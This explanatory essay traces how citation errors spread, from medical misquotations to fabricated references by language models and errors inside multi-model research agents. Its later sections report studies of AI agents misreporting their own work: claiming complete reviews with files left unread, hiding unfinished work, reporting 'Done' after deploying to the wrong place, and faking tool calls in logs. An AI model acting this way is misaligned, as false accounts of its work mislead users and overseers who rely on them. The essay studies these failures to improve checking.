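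Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from the ordinary observation that chatbots answer questions, and argue that answering a question implies having knowledge, beliefs and intentions. If so, a chatbot makes an assertion when it says how wide the crack is. A critic can reply that a chatbot "answers" only in the loose sense in which a calculator does. Cappelen and Dever reject that reply, but much of their argument depends on its being wrong.

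A more modest case for testimony relies on accountability. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statement about bereavement fares. On this view, the chatbot speaks for the company, much as a press officer does. That works well for fares, which the airline sets, but less well for the bridge, because a developer can take responsibility for training its model carefully without vouching for the figure of 11 millimetres.

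Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne take a middle position in *Chatting with Bots* (2024). They compare chatbots to children who are still learning to assert things, and call what chatbots produce "proto-assertion".

The case against treating a model's answer as testimony seems stronger when the claim is recalled from training, since usually nobody has checked that particular claim and the model cannot name anyone to ask about it. The answer can still be evidence. A thermometer reading is not testimony, yet it has a likelihood ratio, and so does the answer of a model with a known record on similar questions.

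Even if a model's answers count as testimony, its claim about the crack is secondhand, because the model did not measure it. But when the model works out a sum itself, it is the source of the result, and a reader can check the working.

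## How do misquotations spread, and what do models add?

Scholars misreported one another long before language models existed, and medical researchers have measured how often. They open the sources that an article cites and check whether the article reports each one accurately. A citation that fails this check is a *quotation error*. In an early example of a minor error, an article referred to "42 patients" when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a major error, the source doesn't support the claim at all, as when an article described memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the syndrome.

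Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of references had a quotation error and 11.9% had a major one. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, added 18 studies and lowered the estimates to 16.9% and 8.0%.

The estimate fell because Baethge and Jergas divided the number of errors by citations instead of references, not because authors had become more careful. An article cites each of its references about 1.56 times on average. Suppose one has 50 references, cites them 78 times in total and gets 13 of those citations wrong. Dividing the errors by references gives 26%, and dividing them by citations gives 17%. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated their original 28 studies the second way, the old figure became 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy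 of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, made a similar correction and got 14.5%.

About one quotation in six is wrong, and the rate has not changed noticeably in forty years. The true rate could be higher, because the error rate averaged 12.7% in the 22 studies where Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of citations, and 21.5% in the other 24.

### Copying a reference unread

Misquotations may spread partly because authors cite papers they haven't looked at. *Read before you cite!*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, uses misprints in reference lists to estimate how often this happens. If two authors give the same wrong four-digit page number, coincidence is very unlikely, so the later one probably copied the reference from someone else's list.

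Their main example is a famous physics paper from 1973 with N = 4,300 citations. T = 196 of these contained a misprint, but there were only D = 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times. The other 151 misprinted citations were therefore copies, and each new misprint was copied 151/45 = 3.4 times on average. If authors copy correct references just as often, then each reference taken from the original paper also led to 3.4 copies. The share of citers who consulted the original is

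R = 1/(1 + 3.4) = D/T ≈ 0.23.

People can also make new misprints while copying. Allowing for that gives

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) ≈ 0.22,

and a version that follows the copying from the first citation onward gives 0.17. Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that only about 20% of citers read the original.

The weakest inference is that someone who copied a reference didn't read the paper. A physicist could read the paper and then copy the reference from a list on her desk. In *An introduction to the theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that not reading is the most natural explanation, though they admit they can't prove it. They had argued earlier that, before the internet, copying a reference saved no effort for anyone who had the paper at hand.

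That argument is weaker now. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found 16 conference papers that gave the same wrong title for a machine-learning paper called "AugMix". They traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. The misprint method would count 15 of the 16 citers as copying from one another, although all of them could have read the paper and then copied the citation from the button.

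Other estimates of copying vary widely. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, a longer paper by Simkin and Roychowdhury, mentions one earlier count of 23% and another of six papers out of seven.

If four in five citers copy their references but only one quotation in six is wrong, most copied citations must still report the source correctly, assuming these rates are similar in physics and medicine. But an author who doesn't open the source can't notice when an earlier author has misreported it.

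### Five sentences about addiction

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick about addiction among hospital patients. According to Becker's editorial in the medical journal *BMJ*, the letter covered 39,946 inpatients, about a third of whom had received narcotics. It reported four cases of addiction and gave no supporting data.

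In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues at the University of Toronto published an analysis of all 608 citations they could find of the letter. Two reviewers judged each one independently. According to The Cullman Times' *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter*, nearly 500 of the citing articles did not mention that the patients were in hospital.

Dropping that qualifier changed what the letter seemed to show. Its patients received opioids during brief hospital stays, supervised by medical staff. Their experience is weak evidence of what happens to people who take the pills at home for years for back pain, but doctors later prescribed opioids to such patients.

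Some authors also made the claim stronger. The letter had called addiction rare, but CBS News quotes one author who wrote that patients in pain with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". Another referred to the short letter as "studies". David Juurlink, who led the Toronto analysis, told CBS that opioid manufacturers then used the letter to convince doctors that addiction was not a concern.

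NPR Illinois (2017) quotes the Toronto researchers as writing that they believe this pattern "contributed to the North American opioid crisis". Citation counts can't establish that, because they don't show what doctors read or how much it affected their prescribing. Anyone can confirm the misquotation, though, by comparing the citations with the five sentences they cite. Even an accurate citation would have rested on weak evidence. Juurlink pointed out that hospital databases in 1980 could easily have missed cases, including any discovered after patients went home.

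Some accounts of the affair contain new errors. The Christian Science Monitor's *The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter* states that nearly 40,000 patients were given the drugs, which lowers the implied rate of addiction from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 10,000. Rutgers' *The Four-Sentence Letter Behind the Rise of Oxycontin* reports two cases of addiction instead of four, and its title miscounts the letter's five sentences.

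### How a hypothesis became a fact

The opioid letter was a single source that many people misreported directly. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced a claim that spread through chains of papers citing other papers. Many researchers believed that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed this claim and the 675 citations between them.

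Four experimental papers from one laboratory first supported the claim, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. None of the four measured how many muscle fibres were affected. Six other papers contained results that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of those, independent laboratories examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres.

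Later authors mostly ignored the contrary results. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Two of the six contrary papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, and its researchers never cited one of them again.

Authors also cited reviews as if they were experiments. Greenberg counted *citation paths*, the routes a reader could take from paper to paper by following references. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, those 14 citations create 40 paths from the papers to the experiments, without any new data. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553. One review lay on 63% of all paths, and four reviews by a single research group lay on 95%.

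Some authors misreported the papers they cited. One laboratory had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and found them in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation. An early paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later one cited it as stating that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations given in support of this idea, nine were to papers that didn't discuss timing.

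Greenberg showed that the original claim was accepted far more widely than the evidence justified, not that it was false. The 220,553 paths make the problem look larger than it is, because paths multiply quickly in any well-connected literature. The share of citations that went to supportive papers is a better measure. Greenberg also judged most of the papers alone, with a second investigator checking 17% of them. But any specialist could have read all ten experimental papers, and the authors who ignored six of them seem to have relied on what the reviews mentioned.

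### Three things that can be wrong with a citation

Suppose an article says that a crack in a bridge is 11 millimetres wide and cites a source. The citation can fail in three ways, each harder to detect than the last.

| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | The article cites an inspection report that nobody wrote | Search catalogues and databases |
| The source doesn't say this | It cites the engineer's note, which says 17 millimetres | Open the source and compare |
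| The source only repeats someone else | It cites an encyclopedia that copied a blog | Open the source, find where it got the claim, and continue from there |

Language models have made the first fault much easier to commit. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science and searched for the titles. Of about 332,000 references, half didn't exist or had the wrong title. The rate ranged from 14.2% for a DeepSeek model to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was higher for references with recent dates, at 98.8% for 2025 compared with 27.6% for 2000.

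These figures are a poor guide to current practice because all 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and people seldom ask for 30 references on a broad subject at once. The rates also depend heavily on the task. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models on other subjects and found rates between 11.4% and 56.8%. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work, and none produced formal references unless asked.

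Invented references are much less common in print. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million citations in papers from eight computer science conferences. Software flagged the titles it couldn't match, and 16 assistants spent about a month searching for them by hand. They confirmed 739 faulty references, or about one in 3,000, and couldn't trace 603 of those at all. The share of papers with at least one faulty reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. Models are the most likely reason for the increase, but not for every case, since one untraceable reference was in a paper from 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

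These references still get into papers only if people fail to catch them. In a survey of 94 researchers by the same team, 41.5% said they paste ready-made references without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI, 13 said they cite papers it suggests without reading them.

Naser suggests asking several models, because a work that at least three of them named turned out to be real 95.6% of the time. This filter is useful, but the models aren't independent. If they all learned from pages that give AugMix the wrong title, they could all repeat the error. Their agreement also shows only that a paper exists, so a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain would pass both this test and the title search.

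### Can models tell when a source says something else?

In *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested whether models can detect that second fault. They sorted incorrect citations into nine kinds and collected 1,453 example citations, 504 of them correct. Most of the errors are artificial. For part of the set, the researchers deliberately distorted accurate statements about computing papers. The models received each statement with the relevant passage from the source and had to choose a label.

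The last column of the table gives the range of F1 scores for eight models with reasoning switched on. F1 combines the share of a model's uses of a label that were right with the share of true cases it found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Label | Example | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | The source says nothing about the claim | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Correct | | 504 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Numeric error | 30% becomes 50% | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
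| Opposite | "An impact" becomes "no effect" | 92 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Entity error | One AI model's name replaces another's | 116 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Tortured phrase | "Machine learning" becomes "device learning" | 47 | 0.26–0.82 |
| Over-generalisation | A finding about Twitter becomes one about all social media | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Over-specific | A general finding becomes a narrow one | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
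| Partial evidence | The source supports only part of the claim | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Other | | 18 | 0.00–0.06 |

The models easily recognised when a source had nothing to do with the claim. Such citations do appear in print. For example, a fault in the system that links references to papers once led thousands of unrelated studies to cite an article about moths.

They did much worse at identifying over-generalisation, the error most authors made with the opioid letter when they left out its hospital setting. Another real case involves a survey of how many focus groups researchers typically use. The survey recommended no number, but when its authors checked 205 articles that cited it, about half had presented its description of common practice as advice.

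A model that picks the wrong label may still have noticed that something is wrong, but it is unclear how often this happens because the published figures conflict. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also used the same answers to score the models only on whether they separated correct citations from incorrect ones, and report averages of 92% to 97%. But no model scored above 0.86 on the correct citations. Even with a perfect score on the incorrect ones, the average could not exceed 0.93, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

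Some of the labels are also debatable. In one example, a dataset had 278 more entries than an older one, and the citation gave the difference as 300. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated the difference and accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation. The researchers counted this as a mistake, though many readers would accept 300 too.

### Altered quotations in court

Invented or altered quotations have appeared in court filings as well as in AI answers about the news. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. They then built a test from 1,000 excerpts of real appeal briefs written before 2022 and 300 statements by language models about what courts had decided.

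They put one of five errors into half of the excerpts: a case that doesn't exist, the wrong name for a case, the wrong page, an altered quotation or a false account of the decision. To alter a quotation, they replaced one or two words with near-synonyms, which kept the meaning but attributed to the court words it never wrote. For example, a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions".

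With access to web search and a free legal database called CourtListener, GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations, 83.2% of the false accounts and 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Page numbers were hard to check partly because free copies of court decisions often lack them. The weaker models found only around half of the altered quotations, so the paper's claim that these are among the errors all models struggle with most fits them much better than it fits GPT-5.

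GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. It found 84.4% of all errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. Some false alarms came from gaps in the free database CourtListener. Of 132 correct citations missing from it, Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 65.9% as fabricated and GPT-5 labeled 25.0%.

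### The fault that few people count

None of these tests covers a source that contains the cited claim but only repeats it from someone else. Xu and colleagues searched for titles. *How Are Citations Wrong?* has no label for secondhand reports, so it would count citing the encyclopedia for the crack's width as correct. The five legal errors don't include this problem either. *LaunderBench* does test whether models notice that sources share an origin, but it mainly uses invented pages, so it can't show how common the problem is in published work.

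The best figures come from medicine again. Baethge and Jergas call these citations *secondary quotations* and estimate that they make up 5.3% of all quotations. Only 18 of the 46 studies they reviewed measured them, and the results vary so much that another study could plausibly find anything from 1% to 36%. Studies that measure them generally treat them as minor errors and include them in the total error count.

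This fault is neglected partly because comparing a claim with a single passage doesn't reveal it. The checker has to find out where the cited source got the claim, which may mean opening several more documents. The checker also has to judge whether a secondhand report is a problem. A textbook, for example, is a good source for the boiling point of water, even though it reports the figure secondhand.

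American lawyers have a helpful convention that scientific reference lists lack. When they cite a court that repeats another court's words, they note that it is quoting. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson cite three decisions that call fabricated citations "an abuse of the adversary system", and mark two of them as quoting the first. The later courts presumably agreed with the phrase, so their decisions carry some weight of their own, but a reader can see that only one court came up with it.

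### Could models repair the chains?

The search for Greenberg's map began with 766 papers, and someone had to extract every relevant statement and the citations attached to it. A model could do much of this work. For each claim, it would open the cited source, find the relevant passage and check whether the authors had made the measurement themselves or cited someone else. It would follow the citations back to the data, then compare the original wording with the latest version. *Micropublications* proposes a format for storing such links between individual claims, so that later readers wouldn't have to trace them again.

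The legal results give a rough idea of how well current checkers would do on the medical article, where 13 of the 78 citations were wrong. At the same rates, GPT-5 would find 11 of the errors and raise 16 false alarms, while Claude Code would find eight and raise two or three. A person could check either list much faster than all 78 citations. There would probably be somewhat more false alarms in practice, since errors were more common in the legal test. The medical errors would also be of different kinds.

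Tracing a claim through a chain of citations multiplies the work of checking it. GPT-5 needed about 15 steps for each legal excerpt, though the typical excerpt cited only two cases, and it ran out of its 30 allowed steps on 29.5% of the excerpts. But a model would have to read an influential review only once, however many papers cite it. Access may be a bigger obstacle, because a checker that can't open a source can't tell whether the statement there is secondhand. About a fifth of the court decisions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

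Reading every cited source would have exposed many of the errors in both histories. It would have shown that the opioid letter was about hospital patients, and that "may represent early changes" was only a suggestion. But it would not reliably have turned up the six papers with contrary results about β amyloid, because most papers that discussed the claim didn't cite them. To find those, a model has to search for evidence on the claim itself, beyond what the reference lists include.

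## What follows for AI research agents and the people who check them?

A research agent is an AI system that answers a question by searching the web and writing a long report with citations. Several models usually share the work. A *searcher* fetches pages and shortens them into excerpts or summaries. A *researcher* turns the results of several searches into notes. A lead model, often called the *orchestrator*, decides what to look up and writes the report.

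The lead model therefore often cites pages it has never read. Suppose the searcher opens the newspaper article about the cracked bridge, the researcher writes "crack 11 millimetres wide" with a link to the article, and the lead model puts both in its report. A reader will assume that the report's author read the article, but the lead model read only the researcher's note, much like a physicist who copies a reference from someone else's list.

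In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of errors in three systems with public code. In May 2026, these systems held the top three places among open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a leaderboard for research agents. Nvidia's AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 as its lead model and a much smaller model, Nemotron Nano 30B, to write notes. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 as its lead, GPT-5 mini for notes and draft chapters, and GPT-5 nano to summarise pages. TrajectoryKit uses one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, throughout.

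### Testing each model against what it received

The usual test compares each sentence of the final report with the pages it cites. It can show that a sentence fails, but not which model caused the failure. Hirsch and colleagues instead compared each model's sentences with the material that model had received, which they assumed was correct.

GPT-5 mini acted as the judge. It first copied out every passage in the input that supported the sentence. If those passages didn't fully support it, the sentence was a hallucination. Otherwise the judge set aside the passages that had no citation and asked whether the rest were still enough. Last, it checked whether the sentence carried the citations it needed. This gives four kinds of error:

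| Error | What went wrong | Example from AI-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The input doesn't fully support the sentence | A researcher invented commands for Google's cloud service and cited the real manual, which doesn't contain them |
| Uncited input reliance | The sentence depends on input that had no source | The lead model repeated a researcher's uncited remark about interpreting financial models |
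| Uncited output | The input had a source but the sentence has none | The lead model paraphrased Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the link |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence cites only some of the sources it needs | A researcher took two figures about the firm PwC from different pages and cited only one page |

Only the first error casts doubt on the claim itself, and even a hallucination in this sense can be true. The judge labeled a sentence about Japanese consumers a hallucination because parts of it were missing from the lead model's input, but the study cited in the sentence discusses some of those points. The lead model may have known the study from its training.

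The researchers sampled up to ten sentences per role from each of 20 research questions. The table shows the share with a mistake.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | |
| Summary of one page | | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | | |
| Plan for the report | 22.0% | | |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
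| Draft chapters | | 61.6% | |
| Lead model's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

These figures are rough, since the method agreed with the human verdict on 76% of the 50 sentences that people also labelled. But the gap between summarising one page and combining several is far too large for labelling errors to explain. GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in MS-Agent, made almost no mistakes when summarising a single page. Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes in AI-Q's notes and 92% of those in MS-Agent's, so the gap isn't only due to one page being easier to cite.

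The lead models in AI-Q and MS-Agent made fewer mistakes than the researcher models that wrote the notes, and most of the lead models' mistakes concerned citations. But the lead models are also stronger, so the difference could come from the role, the model, or both. In TrajectoryKit, where every role uses the same small model, hallucinations were the most common mistake at every stage.

### Which errors reach the reader?

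Much of what the researchers write never appears in the final report, so Hirsch and colleagues also took each sentence in the final reports that its cited pages didn't support, and traced it back, starting with the lead model, until they found a model that had made an error.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of these errors began with the lead model, 14.8% with a researcher and 0.4% with the searcher. In MS-Agent, 52.6% began with the lead model and the rest with the model that drafts the chapters. In TrajectoryKit, all of them began with the lead model, often because it had attached an invented statistic to a real page.

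Multiplying the rates for each role along the chain gives a badly wrong estimate for the final report. AI-Q's search summaries were correct 38.0% of the time, its notes 29.2% and its lead model's sentences 69.1%. The product is about 8%, yet the cited pages supported 58.7% of the sentences in its reports that needed a citation. The lead model chooses which notes to use and also receives excerpts from the cited pages, so a claim doesn't have to pass through every error-prone step. The tests also differ, since the role-by-role test compares a sentence with a model's input and the final test compares it with the cited pages.

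The 84.7% figure needs similar care. The trace stops at the first error it reaches, so if a researcher invents a fact and the lead model then drops the citation, the error is attributed only to the lead model. The notes could therefore contribute to more errors than the 14.8% attributed to them.

One of the traced errors began with a claim, in a search summary about the U.S. Space Force, that a new office would put tracking data on objects between the Earth and the Moon into joint databases for military and civilian users. None of the pages behind the summary contained this commitment. The researcher model repeated the claim and attached the summary's links. The lead model then wrote "Public reporting indicates", followed by the claim and links to real articles. Both later models accurately reported what they received, but the final text attributes to journalists a claim that a machine made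 up.

MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the internal number of a note instead of a web page, so readers couldn't open the source.

### Giving the lead model the excerpts

The low error rate for excerpts suggested an easy fix. Hirsch and colleagues removed the researchers' notes from AI-Q's input to the lead model, leaving only excerpts from the pages the notes cited. In a separate version, they kept the notes and added one sentence to the lead model's instructions, telling it not to use information without a citation. They ran each version on 50 questions.

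| | Sentences whose cited pages support them | Citation precision | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Citation precision is roughly the share of citations that are relevant to the sentence they are attached to. Both changes helped without lowering the quality score, but the gains of about five points in the first column are not much larger than the standard errors of three to four points. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than those errors imply because all three versions answered the same questions.

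The added instruction mainly reduced sentences with no citation, which fell from 48% to 13% of the lead model's errors. Citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60% of its errors, so the share of other citation errors must have roughly doubled. The instruction apparently did more to make the model cite a source than to make it cite the right one.

An excerpt can still mislead if it leaves out a sentence that changes the meaning or comes from a page that only copied the claim.

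### Working links and unsupported claims

A reader who clicks on a citation and finds a real page on the right subject is likely to trust the sentence. Two studies show that finding such a page is weak evidence that it supports the sentence.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten older models and research agents had cited. Between 3% and 13% were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. When the team let three models test their own links and replace the bad ones, dead links fell below 1% for all three, and GPT-5.1's fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, ran the same test but kept proposing links that the test had already rejected.

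Checking that a link works doesn't show whether the page supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, asked 14 models to research 130 questions, then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but pages supported the facts only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time.

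The researchers also varied how many times two models could use their tools, mainly to search and open pages. Support fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues think that models mix up their sources when they have too many. That may explain part of the decline, but the researchers' scoring could also produce some of it. They score each citation separately against the whole sentence, so when a sentence correctly combines facts from two pages, both citations can fail. Models that read more pages presumably write more such sentences. The starting scores are also uncertain, because two tool calls can't produce many citations. Still, Opus 4.6 lost 22 points while GPT-5.4 lost 62, which suggests that deeper search need not cause such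 a large drop.

### Full marks for a copy

Suppose a research agent cites the encyclopedia for the width of the crack. The citation passes all three tests, although the encyclopedia only copied the figure. It might even do better on them than a citation of the engineer's own note, which reads "I measured the crack this morning" and doesn't name the bridge.

Citation-support scores don't measure where the cited page got its information, often by design. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, instructs its citation judge to consider whether the source backs the claim, "not writing quality or source authority". This makes the judge's task simpler and its verdicts more consistent. But training a model to maximise such a score doesn't reward it for looking for the engineer's note once it has found the encyclopedia.

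Several other measures come closer. *DeepTRACE* (2025) finds the smallest set of pages that supports everything in an answer and reports its size as a share of all the pages listed. An answer that lists five copies of one note for a single claim gets a usefully low score of 1/5, but so does one that lists five independent inspections. *Super Research* (2026) flags reports that rely too heavily on one page, but it would not flag five copies cited equally often. In *CompareDR* (2026), a judge assesses separately whether the citation supports the claim and whether other evidence confirms it, but not who made the observation. *CiteEval* (2025) comes closest because it lets a judge replace a relevant citation when another source would be "more helpful". This would catch the encyclopedia if the engineer's note were among the available pages and the judge preferred it.

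A better score would ask, for each claim the page supports, whether that page is the origin and, if not, whether the reader can find out what is. It might work like this:

| What the agent writes | What it cites | Citation support | Score with origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The crack is 11 millimetres wide." | The engineer's note | 1 | 1 |
| "The engineer measured 11 millimetres, the newspaper reports." | The newspaper | 1 | 1 |
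| "The crack is 11 millimetres wide." | The newspaper, which names the engineer | 1 | 0.5 |
| "The crack is 11 millimetres wide." | The encyclopedia, which names nobody | 1 | 0 |

The second answer gets full marks because it identifies the report as secondhand and names who made the measurement. An evaluator would also count the separate origins behind each claim, so that five copies of the same report count as one origin.

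The weights are arbitrary, and the rule is worth applying only to claims that are surprising, disputed or central to the argument. The scorer will sometimes fail to trace a claim, and marking that claim "origin unknown" is fairer than scoring it zero. A model could also learn to add "the newspaper reports" to every claim, so the scorer has to check the attribution as well as the fact.

### An agent's account of its own work

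Agents also report on their own work, as when a coding agent tells its user which files it read, what it changed and whether the tests passed. That account is primary testimony because it comes from the agent that did the work, and another model's summary of it is a secondhand report. The log of commands and their output is also a primary source, but it isn't a statement by anyone.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared such accounts with the logs. They gave 12 models long reviewing jobs, such as auditing the code of a billing service, and asked them to describe how they had done the work. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In the final answers from those runs, agents claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time and didn't mention the unread files another 27.5% of the time.

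Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. In a separate experiment with six of the models, agents opened more files when told to delegate to sub-agents. When a review was still incomplete, though, they hid this in the final answer between 83% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

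The researchers designed these jobs to be long and tedious because shorter ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions that developers had agreed to share. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of the reports.

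*AgentSWE* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to build and improve other agents. All nine of the agents' reports that conflicted with the logs had claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the logs. The numbers are small, but this is what one would expect if training rewards apparent success, as Smyth and colleagues suspect. An agent's admission of failure is therefore much stronger evidence than its claim of success.

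Developers have begun to measure the problem. Anthropic states that its model Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have completed a task.

An earlier statement from the same company shows how quickly such evidence becomes secondhand. Before releasing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of its safety assessment with internal discussions. In its review, printed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 wrote that internal reports and "preliminary measurements suggested" that Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable". Smyth and colleagues then wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the behaviour. Their summary is fair, but it omits that Anthropic was commenting on a review by Mythos 5, and that Mythos 5 was in turn describing measurements it called preliminary.

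### How "all tests passed" reaches a manager

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair its payment program. This lead agent gives the job to a sub-agent, which makes the repair and runs the payment tests against a stand-in for the bank's server. The log shows 212 tests passed and 14 skipped. The sub-agent then changes one more line and doesn't run the tests again.

| Reader | What the reader sees | What it supports | What remains unknown |
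|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who opens the log | The commands, the results and the later change | 212 tests passed on the earlier version | Whether the final version works with the real bank |
| The lead agent | "All payment tests passed." | The sub-agent reports a successful test run | Whether it skipped any tests, and which version it tested |
| The engineer | "The repair is complete and all tests passed." | The lead agent reports success | Whether the lead agent saw the results, and whether "all" covers more than payments |
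| The manager | "Payments are fixed and fully tested." | The engineer is willing to vouch for the repair | Whether any person has looked at the log |

The report can become inaccurate without anyone in this chain lying, because each message is a little shorter and broader than the one before. The manager can hold the engineer responsible for what he told her, but he can't hold the lead agent responsible in the same way. If the engineer only asks the lead agent whether it is sure, it may repeat the same sentence. He learns more by asking for the test results and the version they belong to.

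A real result can also be about something other than what the agent claims. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent passed 225 tests, sent its code somewhere other than where the user had asked, and reported "Done". In another, an agent announced that a new version was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the old one.

A log is a good check only if the agent can't write it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, that found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Software outside the agent's control should therefore record the commands and their results.

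### Checking without reading everything

People use summaries because checking every source takes too long. One of the research agents in Rao and colleagues' study, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited an average of 113 links per question. Spending three minutes on each would take more than five and a half hours, and most of that time would go on claims that don't affect the reader's decision. A manager who had to read every test log would gain little from delegating the work. She needs a summary that lets her trace any claim back to its evidence.

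Typed source records are one way to provide this. In a design by Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, every record has a label such as "observation", "quotation", "interpretation" or "generated", and a list of the records it came from, called its parents. The origins of a record r are then easy to compute:

- if r has no parents, Roots(r) = {r};
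- otherwise, Roots(r) is the union of its parents' roots.

As long as every record lists what it was based on, five summaries of the engineer's note all trace back to the same origin and count as one source.

Labels may not be enough for a weak model. Alpay and Alpay gave a very small model (half a billion parameters) labelled records and 64 yes-or-no questions, and it answered 45 correctly. Adding a machine-written summary that contradicted the original record lowered the score to 34, and adding five copies lowered it to 32, the score expected from guessing. When the summaries were removed beforehand, the model received exactly the same text as at first, so it again scored 45. Stronger models can use labels well, as the experiment with Opus's provenance records showed, but leaving out material that should carry no weight is safer than asking a model to ignore it.

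Yang and colleagues recommend something similar for work reports. Anyone who claims success should state which version the claim concerns, the conditions of the test, the record that supports the claim and whatever is still unchecked. The sub-agent could have written, "212 payment tests passed with a stand-in for the bank and 14 were skipped. I have changed one line since." The manager can read that in a few seconds and know what to ask for next.

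Spot checks catch some of what the labels miss. A sensible plan is to check every claim that the decision depends on and a random sample of the rest. If one claim in ten is wrong, ten random checks will find at least one error about 65% of the time, and 22 checks about 90% of the time. Errors also tend to cluster. Of the 162 reports in which Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim, 100 contained more than one, so one failed check is a good reason to examine the whole report. The checker has to compare claims with the original source, because the false claim about the Space Force would have passed a comparison with the researcher's note.

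Software can do the most tedious part of the checking, which is confirming that quotations match the source exactly. Hirsch and colleagues required their judge to copy supporting passages word for word, and a program rejected any passage that didn't appear in the input and made the judge try again. A research agent could apply the same rule to the notes it passes to its lead model.

Another model can help judge whether a claim fits the evidence. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a work report with the log and looks for the kinds of error they had found in earlier cases. It caught 87.0% of the false or unsupported claims, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7%. The detector's verdict is also a secondhand report, and it missed about one bad claim in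 eight, so it is best used to choose which parts of the log a person checks first.
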